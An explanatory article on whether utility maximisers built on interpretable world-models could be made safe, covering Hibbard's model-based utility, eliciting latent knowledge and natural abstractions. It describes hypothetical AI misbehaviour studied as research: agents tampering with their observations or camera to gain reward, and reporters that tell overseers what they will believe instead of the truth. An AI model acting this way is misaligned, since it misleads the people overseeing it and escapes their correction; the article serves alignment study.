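# Utility maximisers with interpretable world-models: could they be made safe before AGI arrives?

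## What is being proposed, and why does timing matter?

A utility maximiser with an interpretable world-model is one proposed design for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The AI would plan using a model of the world that people can at least partly read. Its designers would find the things they care about in that model, such as diamonds or human beings, and write the AI's goal in terms of them. The design is attractive because people would choose what the AI pursues, rather than training it in the ordinary way and hoping it picks up the intended aims. Nobody has built an AGI this way. Much of the disagreement about the design is over whether researchers can finish the work it needs before somebody builds AGI by other means.

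The recipe itself is short. Use the model to predict what would follow from each available action, give every outcome a number, and take the action whose outcomes score highest on average. In symbols:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here $a$ is an action and $s$ is a state of the world that might result from it. $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of that state if the AI takes the action, and $U(s)$ is a number for how good the state is. The sum is the action's expected utility, and "argmax" selects the action with the largest sum.

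Suppose a machine is guarding a diamond in a vault with a poor lock. It can leave the diamond there or move it to a better vault, but the move could chip it.

| Action | Intact (U = 10) | Chipped (U = 6) | Stolen (U = 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 8.00 |
| Move it | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 8.28 |

Moving the diamond scores 0.60 × 10 + 0.38 × 6 + 0.02 × 0 = 8.28, so the machine moves it. If the owner minds chips more and lowers the middle utility from 6 to 4, the score falls to 7.52 and the machine leaves the diamond where it is. The owner can change the machine's behaviour by changing one number in its goal, without changing its predictions, which is the kind of control the proposal aims for. The danger is that the machine ignores harms missing from the table, such as an injury to a guard during the move.

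The probabilities come from the AI's world-model, which represents the state of the world and predicts the results of actions. The scores come from a rule called the utility function. A planner searches for actions that score well, which is trivial with two actions but very hard with the endless possible plans of real life. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network represents and computes internally. Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out in *on optimism for interpretability* that researchers already have complete access to a network's internal numbers but often don't know what those numbers stand for.

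Programmers are unlikely to write an AGI's world-model by hand. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world-model would form by itself inside a network, given enough video, simulations and other data. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought that it would take an entirely new architecture. If the model does form by itself, its variables will not be labelled. Most of the difficulty of the proposal lies in working out which parts of the model represent things we care about, such as whether a diamond is intact.

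### Scoring the picture or scoring the diamond

A designer might try to avoid the trouble by defining the goal in terms of what the machine's camera shows, giving it 10 points whenever the image contains an intact diamond. The machine could then earn the points by taping a photograph of a diamond over the lens, which is easier than guarding a real one in a vault.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set out to repair this fault. He started from an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined an agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that rewrites the agent's observations before they reach it. Suppose the agent's observations include a reward between 0 and 1. A working box lets it observe a reward of 1 forever, instead of averaging some smaller amount $r$. If the agent assigns probability $p$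 to the box's existing, using the box is worth at least $p$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$. Using the box is therefore the better choice once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$, which is about 0.77 when $r$ is 0.7. The agent can bring $p$ arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. Hibbard notes that this is not a complete proof, but takes the problem seriously.

His repair has two stages. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states of that model:

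$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

The history is $h$, and $q_0$ is the model that best explains it. Each $z$ is one possible sequence of the world's hidden states, given that history. The agent scores each possibility and weights the score by that possibility's probability. Hibbard got the idea by reflecting on his own motives. As he wrote, he couldn't see his dogs, but he judged them reasonably happy because his mental model had them resting in the kitchen. Watching a film on television would change what he saw and heard, but not what he believed about the dogs.

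He tested the idea on a toy world of three on-off variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent scores 1 when it sets its own switch to match the hidden third variable, and 0 otherwise. It can also overwrite both of its observations, which makes a simple delusion box. With accurate observations, the agent can work out the hidden variable from the value of a visible one a step earlier. If it overwrites them, it has to extrapolate from the old pattern, which has a 1% chance of breaking at every step. Its guesses then get closer to chance over time, and its expected score falls towards 0.5. The agent therefore chooses not to use the box, because it expects to score higher with accurate observations.

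Hibbard offers worked examples but no general theorem, and he points out an exception. In a world without chance, an agent that had learned the rules exactly would gain nothing from further observation. His reasoning still applies to the diamond example. A machine with a model-based goal predicts that after the taping the image will show a diamond, and that the real diamond will be as exposed to thieves as before. Only the second prediction affects the score, so the taping does not raise it. This works as long as the model distinguishes the diamond from its image and the designers have tied the goal to the diamond.

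It is hard to tie the goal to the right part of the agent's model, because the agent learns the model after the designers have specified the utility function. The designers therefore have to write a goal about parts that do not exist yet. Chess avoids this problem because programmers can supply the whole model in advance. At the other extreme, designers who know nothing about the environment cannot write a model-based goal at all. The physical world falls in between. Designers know that it contains people, buildings and pollution, but it is too complex for them to write out the model.

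Hibbard's answer is to write specifications in words, pictures or tables of numbers and have the agent match them to structures in whatever model it has learned. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing fits, or several things do, the agent fails or keeps learning to look for a match. Further learning can also undo a good match by changing the structures that the agent's goal is tied to. Hibbard expected designers to know enough about the world to write specifications that fit. He assumed that suitable matching algorithms would exist and did not describe them.

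Much depends on that assumption. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a later forum essay, explains that human values depend on highly abstract variables, while it is much easier to point an AI at shallow functions of its sense-data. A cruder form of the same worry came up in an older dispute over Hibbard's proposal for machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, feared that such a machine might satisfy its goal with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. *Magical Categories* records Hibbard's reply that a recogniser more accurate than any human would not be fooled by them. That seems right about recognition, but a better recogniser removes the danger only if the AI's goal refers to what it recognises. Otherwise, the AI can know that a drawing is not a happy person and still have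 a goal that the drawing satisfies.

Hibbard also doubted that people would understand an advanced AI's model as a whole. In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he compares a self-driving car with an imaginary AI run by a company called Omniscience. The car's model may place a stop sign 9.31 metres away, which is more exact than the passenger's estimate, but the passenger knows enough to take the wheel. Engineers designed most of the car's model, so they could specify safe responses, such as waiting for a cyclist before turning right. The Omniscience AI learns a detailed model of who influences whom by talking with all the company's customers through personal electronic companions. No human mind could hold that model, so Hibbard concludes that people could not design in safeguards as detailed as the car's. The proposal would have little hope if it required people to understand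 such a model from end to end. Whether it does require this became the main point of an exchange seven years later.

### The 2022 exchange

On 21 March 2022, a newcomer to the forum LessWrong, writing as azsantosk, published *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function*. Azsantosk thought beginners commonly mistook the main problem in AI safety for working out which utility function an AGI should have, as though its makers could then simply install it. Azsantosk blamed this confusion in part on one of the passages in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and argues that simple goals like this would be easier to create than a human-like set of values.

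azsantosk asked how anybody would create even the simple one. A programmer can easily write a program that calculates the digits of pi, but that program is neither intelligent nor in pursuit of anything. In reinforcement learning, where a training process rewards a system for good results, the reward is the target of the training process. The system that comes out of it may follow fixed habits, or may pursue some stand-in for the result its trainers rewarded. The post added that efficient training might require internal rewards for exploration, and that these would bring in further goals of their own. One commenter called the post's claim uncontroversial among experts.

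The user tailcalled disagreed and gave a recipe: predict consequences, score them and pick the best action. Tailcalled conceded that in practice it is hard to get the model, make it interpretable and optimise over it, but thought that many of these limitations "are getting addressed by capabilities research or John Wentworth", a researcher who studies abstraction.

azsantosk and tailcalled had, to some extent, different machines in mind. azsantosk's argument fits an agent trained as a single system, where training determines where the goal ends up. In tailcalled's design, people write the goal as a separate part. Both could be right about their own case, but azsantosk's argument is still a problem for the proposal because the first AGI may well be of the kind azsantosk described. Somebody would then have to find a planner inside it that accepts a new goal, or build a different system around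 its world-model.

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher who focuses on the brain's algorithms, asked whether tailcalled really thought the difficulty of making an AGI with a fully human-interpretable world-model was being addressed. He granted that there was some progress, but "not enough to make me optimistic" that the work would be done in time for AGI.

In response, tailcalled narrowed the claim, saying that the AI's world-model need not be fully interpretable. It would be enough to find or construct "some small set of human commonsense variables" in it. Each variable would plausibly take specialised work. tailcalled did not expect the process to become fully automatic or to suit every architecture, but did expect it to get easier as AI became more capable and researchers understood abstraction better. Byrnes replied that this sounded vaguely similar to approaches he was considering,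 but he did not withdraw his doubt about the timing.

Further down the thread, a commenter returned to the example of counting grains of sand. They observed that the reinforcement-learning agents of the time could not have such a goal unless somebody specified a measurement, such as a sensor reading or a property of a simulation. Setting the goal in the real world, in a way the agent could not cheat, would require an interface that translates language into goals. But people could then use the same interface to ask for a count without overly harmful side effects, or simply ask the AI to do what is good. The commenter's argument leaves it unclear when the simple goal stops being easier to set than the good one.

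tailcalled expected designers to write goals in code, over variables that they had engineered the model to represent well. A hand-written physics simulation would probably contain a data structure from which the program could read off the number of grains. Most of a real world-model would have to be learned, but designers could still make choices that favour the variables they need, at least for some variables: "sand seems easier than goodness."

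The commenter asked what would happen if the designers' assumptions about sand were partly wrong, since nobody's physics is perfect. tailcalled's first idea was to force the model into a geometry with the symmetries of physical space and time, so that designers could check what the model represents at a given location and look for sand there. This would rule out the vast majority of possible architectures. tailcalled added that nobody had tried it, and that simulating the world from its smallest parts might be computationally hopeless. Bad assumptions would give bad results regardless, so designers should assume as little as they can and build systems that fail early and safely and that people can still correct afterwards.

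Neither Byrnes nor tailcalled gave a date or a measurement of progress, so we can't tell from the thread whose informed hunch was better. Much depends on how much of the model people need to understand. Byrnes's doubt is hard to answer if safety requires understanding the model completely, but the work might be small enough to finish if understanding a few variables is enough.

The work may get easier as AI improves, as tailcalled expects, but that help would arrive late, when the most capable models exist and AGI is close. Hibbard's agent similarly learns about its environment first, and switches to its real goal only once its model is good enough. For an AGI, people would have to check that the goal matches the model between these two phases, and a developer in a hurry may leave them little time to do it.

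### Four steps before AGI

Four things have to go right for the proposal to succeed in time. The example here is counting sand, though the target that matters is something more like human flourishing.

1. The concept exists in the model. An AI might predict beaches very well by tracking dunes, currents and the weight of wet sand, and have nothing in it that corresponds to a grain.
2. People can find it. They have to pick out the variable for sand from everything that merely goes along with sand, such as the word "sand" or the look of a beach in photographs.
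3. They can make it the goal. The planner has to choose actions by what they do to that variable, with no other aim left over from training.
4. It stays a good goal. A planner that searches hard may turn up things that the variable counts as sand and no person would. Further learning may also replace the concept of a grain with others, and leave the old goal without a clear meaning.

The proposal needs all four steps to succeed, so moderate confidence in each gives fairly low confidence in the whole. If the first step has a probability of 0.8, and each later one has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. At 0.95 each, it is about 0.81. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps are not independent, since a good theory of abstraction, for instance, would help with the first, second and fourth.

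The steps also differ in how much work they need and how early it can be done. The first may turn out to be true without anyone working on it. Researchers can develop methods for the second and third on today's models, but they will still have to apply them to the AGI's own model, which will not exist until shortly before AGI arrives. The fourth is the hardest to test early, because the failures it concerns may appear only when a strong planner pursues the goal, or after the AI has learned things its designers did not know.

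## How much of the world-model must be understood?

tailcalled's answer to Byrnes was that people need to find only a few commonsense variables in the AI's model, each by its own specialised work. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), the LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis set the bar higher. People should be able to read and edit everything in the world-model, although the AI's plans and values could stay opaque to them. The strictest answer is that people have to understand the AI's goals and reasoning as well, since an AI can have a perfectly good concept of a diamond and no interest in protecting one.

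Ruthenis thinks understanding a whole world-model might not take far more work than understanding a handful of variables, because the whole model may use a single format.

### One format for the whole model

The argument starts from the parts of a mind that use the world-model, which include the planner and whatever habits and shortcuts the AI has learned. When two complicated systems work together, Ruthenis expects a channel to form between them that carries compressed messages in a stable format. The world-model serves many such systems, and the planner must be able to look up any concept because nobody can tell in advance which facts a plan will need. The model should therefore store every concept in much the same way, and continue to do so as it learns. People who worked out this format could then decode the whole world-model at once, just as an engineer who has worked out how a file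 format stores text can open any document in that format.

An AI's habits and goals need not be as orderly as its world-model. Their inputs and outputs have to fit the rest of the system, but no other part uses their internal structure, so people would have to decipher them one at a time. Plans are an intermediate case, since the planner may need to return to a plan it made earlier.

All this assumes that the AI has one world-model rather than a separate small one for each skill. Ruthenis imagines an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If the two activities never affect each other, it can keep a separate model for each. But if its opponent can argue with it during a game, a heated argument may make the opponent's next move worse, and the AI does better if it can use what it learns in one activity in the other. An AI that acts in a wider range of situations has to track more of these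 connections.

The evidence from language models pointed the other way. ROME is a method for editing single facts in a language model. By Ruthenis's account, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome described the tower as though it stood there, but did not mention it when the conversation was about Rome. A model that stored all its information about Rome in one place should have reflected the edit in both cases. Edits to facts about cheese also did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

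Ruthenis saw three possible explanations. The models might have a unified world-model that researchers had failed to see properly. A unified world-model might become useful only at a higher level of ability, perhaps that of AGI. Or there might be no pressure to form one. He was "pretty sure" it was a mix of the first two, but the edits aren't stronger evidence for those two than for the third. The tests also predate 2023, and today's much stronger models could give different results. If a unified world-model appeared only at the level of AGI, researchers would have nothing to practise on until very late.

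Ruthenis's argument has another gap, which he partly concedes. He divides a world-model into a store of concepts and an engine that runs imagined scenarios, and his reasons for expecting a readable format apply mostly to the store. But a planner scores the imagined scenarios, so people would need to recognise the diamond in them too, not only in the AI's general knowledge about diamonds.

One commenter doubted that reading a finished model would be enough, even if people could do it perfectly, because the same physical facts can be divided into things in many different ways. Ruthenis's own example is that one can sort people by country or by profession, and nobody can recover the concept of a mathematician from concepts of nationalities. An AI's training affects which divisions it learns, so several variables might each roughly match a human idea, or none might. The commenter concluded that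 people must look for good goals while shaping how the AI learns. Ruthenis agreed that an AI learns only the concepts it has a use for, but thought "human values" was the only target on his list likely to be so muddled.

### Can the goals stay unread?

Another commenter objected that two agents with the same concepts but different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis replied that he had never claimed otherwise. Under his plan, people could extract the world-model from the trained AI, discard the rest without interpreting its goals, and build a new agent around the concepts they had found.

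That works if the world-model contains no goals of its own. Ruthenis lists this as an unsolved problem, because a system trained to make specific predictions may develop a general search process with its own aims. Advanced prediction may even be impossible without such a process, since the world to be predicted includes people who plan. The part of the system that the designers meant to keep could then contain a planner with its own goals. They would have to read those goals, or at least be able to tell that there were none. This requires much less than understanding all of the AI's reasoning, but a list of concepts would not be enough.

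*Is Interpretability All We Need?*, another forum post, proposes a more modest check on language models. It treats a language model as a simulator of many possible characters and asks only for a reliable warning when the current character is deceitful, psychopathic or another listed bad type. The operator can ignore a supervillain warning when the user wants a comic-book script, but if it appears while the model is helping to plan a disarmament conference, the operator discards the text and starts again. The check covers only traits that somebody has thought to list and that show up in a single pass through the network. It could catch some bad plans, but it does not let people choose what an AI pursues, so it would supplement the utility-maximiser design, not replace it.

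### Matching the AI's concepts to ours

Even if people can read the AI's variables, they still have to say which one is the thing they care about, and this problem is difficult even to state. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) models a person as a utility maximiser whose utility, $u(X)$, depends on the variables $X$ in the person's own world-model. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them rather than senses them directly. We see light and infer trees, cars and other people, but we care about the things themselves. A parent wants a missing child to be living happily somewhere, and would not be satisfied by convincing forged evidence. The pointers problem is to say which functions of the variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to $X$.

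Wentworth shows how some obvious shortcuts fail. An AI could show people pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. Few of the pictures would reveal a genocide in an obscure country, and people would rank a world lower only when the mass graves reached the news, so the AI might learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they cannot foresee what those actions would do. Watching how people behave would not teach it enough either, because someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of her choices will ever affect, and her choices cannot reveal that.

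Some human concepts match nothing in an accurate model of the world. A person might want ghosts to be happy, for example, but ghosts don't exist. An AI that adopted the person's whole model would predict badly, while one that kept its own might have nothing for the goal to refer to. Wentworth thought this was the main conceptual barrier to alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue what people intend. Trees are different because the pattern recurs all over the Earth and examining one tree tells you about others, so even an alien with very different concepts could notice it.

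The problem is smaller for this proposal than the ghost example suggests, because only the concepts in the goal need a match. Ruthenis expected a readable world-model to solve the pointers problem, which seems about right for trees or diamonds. For a concept like happiness, people could find the candidate matches by reading the model, but they would still have to choose between them.

### Asking the model instead of reading it

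People might avoid most of the decoding if they could train the AI to answer questions about what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Their example is a vault whose many devices are too complicated for its owner to operate. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

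Some of those sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers want to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it answers truthfully in the hard ones.

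*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes two reporters that such training might produce. A *direct translator* converts the AI's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. When a theft is too clever for people to spot, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

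Predictable mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong because they always miss one kind of fake. A reporter that perfectly simulates the labellers matches all 1,000 labels, while one that perfectly translates the world-model matches only 990, so training favours the wrong reporter.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this worry. It counts an answer as honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable. Developers can reward the agent only for what they can observe, which includes its answers but not its beliefs. The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and that the training method might produce any agent whose answers earn the best possible reward in training. Under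 these assumptions, the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares two goals. One gives a reward of 1 for the true answer and 0 otherwise, and the other gives a reward of 1 for agreeing with the evaluator. While the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour is best for both goals, so an agent with the second goal passes every test. The goals reward different answers as soon as the evaluator is wrong. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent is dishonest.

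The paper's title overstates its main theorem, which rules out a guarantee but gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear which reporter these methods would favour. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables. This makes the developers' task easier by removing the pointers problem, but the theorem still rules out a guarantee.

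*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and includes that quality in the model's input. It then asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, relying on the model to generalise. The theorem does not imply that this must fail, but the model might learn only what a somewhat better evaluator would accept, and its answers in training might not reveal the difference.

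The theorem does not apply to methods that look inside the AI, because its proof depends on treating two agents alike if they behave alike in training. A method that could inspect their internals might tell them apart, and Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability as future work. An AI's internals probably do contain information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which simple readouts of a language model's internal activity recovered correct answers even though its output was wrong.

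Escaping the theorem doesn't solve the problem, though. Christiano and colleagues had already considered several penalties on a reporter's internal workings and found a counterexample to each. One idea was to favour the simpler reporter, because a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the AI's model and could end up more complicated than the model of human reasoning.

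A subtler idea was to penalise reporters that wait for the predictor's last calculations, because the predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it produces the video. The counterexample was a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond later if the theft can go unnoticed. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still unsettled. A reporter that answers as soon as either point is settled will say "safe", and will finish sooner than the honest reporter.

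These are theoretical worst cases for an idealised predictor, and a real network might be less difficult. Even so, internal feedback helps the utility-maximiser design only to the extent that it already distinguishes the diamond from people's beliefs about the diamond. Researchers can't skip the work on a chosen variable by asking about it. Progress has also been slower than advocates hoped. In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that a year would bring either significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a precise formal framework for the problem, and offered no solution.

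### From sand to human flourishing

How much people have to understand also depends on what they want the AI to pursue.

| Target | What people must identify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sand | Grains and where they are | The AI may track sand only in bulk |
| Diamonds | A kind of crystal, perhaps one particular stone | Telling the stone from a good fake |
| A living human | A body, a life and a continuing person | Unusual cases, such as a mind copied onto a computer |
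| Human flourishing | People, and what makes their lives go well | The concept contains a value judgement |
| Obedience to intended meaning | What a speaker means, in the AI's own terms | It needs a general method of translation |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | Who may correct the AI, and what would count as resisting | It may not be a single concept |

Researchers have mostly studied the easier concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that the leading work on shared concepts repeatedly uses examples such as dogs and volumes of gas, and very rarely discusses friendship or goodness. The post proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges, through dogs, to monogamy and consciousness.

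A commenter on Ruthenis's essay thought that finding simple objects in a world-model differed in kind from finding human values. They were so confident about objects such as chairs that they tended to take finding them for granted. They thought there were plenty of ideas for doing this that looked sufficient and only needed better data. They were very pessimistic about "human values", and had doubts even about "humans" if the word had to cover minds copied onto computers. When asked why abstract concepts should be different, they answered that the most feasible way to learn values was to infer them from behaviour, which leaves far too much undetermined. Wentworth's example of the strangers supports them.

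A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* suspected that even "chair" is not a natural category, since stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. An AI with no interest in sitting might never group them together.

The optimists had two replies about values. The first was that even tiny language networks contain an easily readable signal for whether a text is positive or negative about something, which is close to a measure of how well things suit people. But the signal tracks what people say about a situation, so an AI that maximised it would have the same reason to hide a genocide as the one that learned from pictures. The second and better reply, from Ruthenis, was that a concept can be complicated and still be in the AI's model. Human psychology is complicated too, and any AI that deals with people will have to learn much of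 it. He still did not count on finding "human values" there as one tidy concept, and preferred targets that refer to values indirectly.

As another commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* observed, the definitions of words such as "flourishing", "honesty" and "pest" include a judgement of good or bad. Even if an AI could predict perfectly how everybody uses "flourishing", including where they disagree, its designers would still have to choose whose use to adopt.

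Obedience seems to avoid that choice, and Ruthenis was almost certain that it was achievable. He reasoned that anyone able to decode an unfamiliar world-model has presumably worked out how to translate between two sets of concepts, and can program the AI to translate orders in the same way. That is plausible if people have decoded the whole format, but it doesn't follow from tailcalled's more modest programme, in which they find sand in the world-model by one piece of specialised work and diamonds by another, without ever acquiring a general method. A designer who picks obedience to avoid defining a good life therefore needs much more from interpretability.

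Ruthenis thought corrigibility might be a natural concept and not an arbitrary list of restrictions, which might make it easier to achieve. Another commenter on his essay considered it anti-natural and preferred the goal of defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings. An AI would presumably also need to be honest if people are to correct it. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* worried that honesty makes sense only between agents on a similar level. We don't usually say, for example, that someone who puts out poisoned bait is lying to the ants, and the commenter feared that a far more intelligent AI might not apply the concept to us either.

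Diamonds are probably the best target for testing the method, but a concept that is easy to find can still be hard to install as a goal. A note added in December 2022 to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* calls it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that settles, on reflection, on maximising one such quantity. An AI that cared only about diamonds would also be unsafe. Designers who want to define the goal only in terms of objects could add more of them, each fairly easy to find, but the goal would leave out any harm they forgot, like the injury to the guard.

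## Will an AI's world-model contain human concepts?

People can find where an AI's world-model represents diamonds only if the AI has something like our concept of a diamond. Nobody can yet check whether an AGI would have such a concept. The main reason to expect it is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds in the same world develop similar concepts. If that is true, an AI will learn many of the concepts its designers need even if nobody designs it to.

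The hypothesis comes from Wentworth, who also posed the pointers problem. His *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. A driver following a lorry, for example, needs to know its speed and length but not how the atoms in its bumper are arranged. Wentworth thinks such summaries must fairly often be much shorter than the things they summarise, or science would not work as it does. He proposes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds would settle on about the same ones.

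### What any observer would know about a gas

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. He and his collaborator David Lorell explain it in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of their research. Each collision between molecules multiplies any error in an observer's estimate of their velocities. If each collision multiplies the error by ten, an observer who starts with an error of one part in a billion billion loses track of the velocities after about 18 collisions. A molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times every second.

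The collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. Before long, those three numbers are all that an observer can use to predict the motion of the gas. This is true even for a superintelligence or an alien, because no real observer can measure the velocities perfectly. One observer might record the temperature and another the energy, but each could work out the other's figure.

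Wentworth and Lorell conclude more generally that information that travels a long way, or lasts a long time, must be approximately conserved. But a gas at equilibrium is unusually simple, since three numbers capture the information that survives. Far more information survives in a city, and the hypothesis requires it to include the concepts people care about.

### Natural latents and the translation theorem

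Two agents can make the same predictions using very different models. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a big, complicated neural network that assigns the same probabilities. Does anything in Bob's network correspond to the bias of Alice's die?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer this for one class of concepts. They consider two parts of the world that both agents can observe, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$, which an agent infers. The variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

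- **Mediation:** once you know $\Lambda$, neither part tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The temperature of a settled gas approximately meets both conditions if the two parts are well-separated chunks of the gas. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, examining one chunk doesn't help you predict the other. The colour of a bicycle meets the redundancy condition, since you can see it in any small patch of a photograph of the frame. It probably fails the mediation condition, because the patches also share things like the lighting.

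The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, that they give the same probabilities to everything they might observe, and that each has a latent that meets the mediation condition. Alice can then be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural, and fix the value of Bob's. The two parts are then independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are always equal, since both give Alice's latent. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

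The converse holds because Bob could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his latent. Either choice meets the mediation condition, since someone who knows all of one part can learn nothing more about it from the other. For Alice's latent to follow from Bob's in both cases, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts will meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Its errors are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss:

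$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once you know Bob's. On the right, $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far the parts are from being independent given Bob's latent, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain once you know one of the parts. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small errors in the translation.

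Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. If you know the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second, so the mediation condition holds exactly. You can also estimate the bias from either batch alone, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 1000} \approx 0.016$ for a nearly fair coin. The two estimates will usually be close, so the redundancy condition holds approximately.

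Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a simpler concept, the side that comes up more often. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. The answer is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which is true of about 6% of coins if every bias is equally likely. Those coins leave up to one bit of uncertainty each, and the exact average over all coins is 0.058 bits. Any latent that makes the batches independent, including one in Bob's network, must therefore leave at most twice that average, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the favoured side. The favoured side is not itself a natural latent, because coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both favour heads and behave very differently, but this direction of the proof requires only that Alice's concept be redundant.

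### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the information in a natural latent, but the utility-maximiser proposal also needs that information to be in a variable that people can find and use. Suppose the two parts are photographs of a vault taken a minute apart, and the presence of a diamond is a natural latent between them. Bob could satisfy the theorem by storing the first photograph, because it determines whether there is a diamond. Somebody would still have to write a program that recognises diamonds in photographs.

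Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect that real minds will tend to represent the natural latent itself. It is the smallest variable that makes the two parts independent, since every other variable that does so must contain it. Representing it therefore suits a system that predicts one part from the other and has limited room to pass information along. This fits Ruthenis's argument that the parts of a mind exchange compressed messages, but it is an intuition about efficient systems that the theorem does not prove.

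Many pairs of things have no exact natural latent. A father's height helps predict his son's, but no number you could calculate exactly from either height alone would explain the connection. We also can't tell from the theorem which everyday concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell work out the errors for the coin, but discuss gases and dice only informally.

*The Plan* lists many open problems. The theory of natural latents explains much about which information has to pass between parts of the world, but much less about how a mind would represent it. Natural latents may identify the variables that belong in a law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, without giving the law relating them. Wentworth and Lorell also cannot yet generate realistic small-scale details from a summary.

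They understand minds even less well than physical systems. They want to know how training turns a pattern in the data into a structure inside a network, ideally without having to know the pattern in advance. They call this question "wide open".

### Do different networks agree?

Researchers can also compare existing networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They tested it on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. More capable language models tended to agree more with the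 vision models.

Some of the other evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact of network size. Huh and colleagues had also used measures that compare the whole arrangement of items in two networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such measures give wide networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Deep networks also have more layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be a coincidence. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures to see what scores arise by chance.

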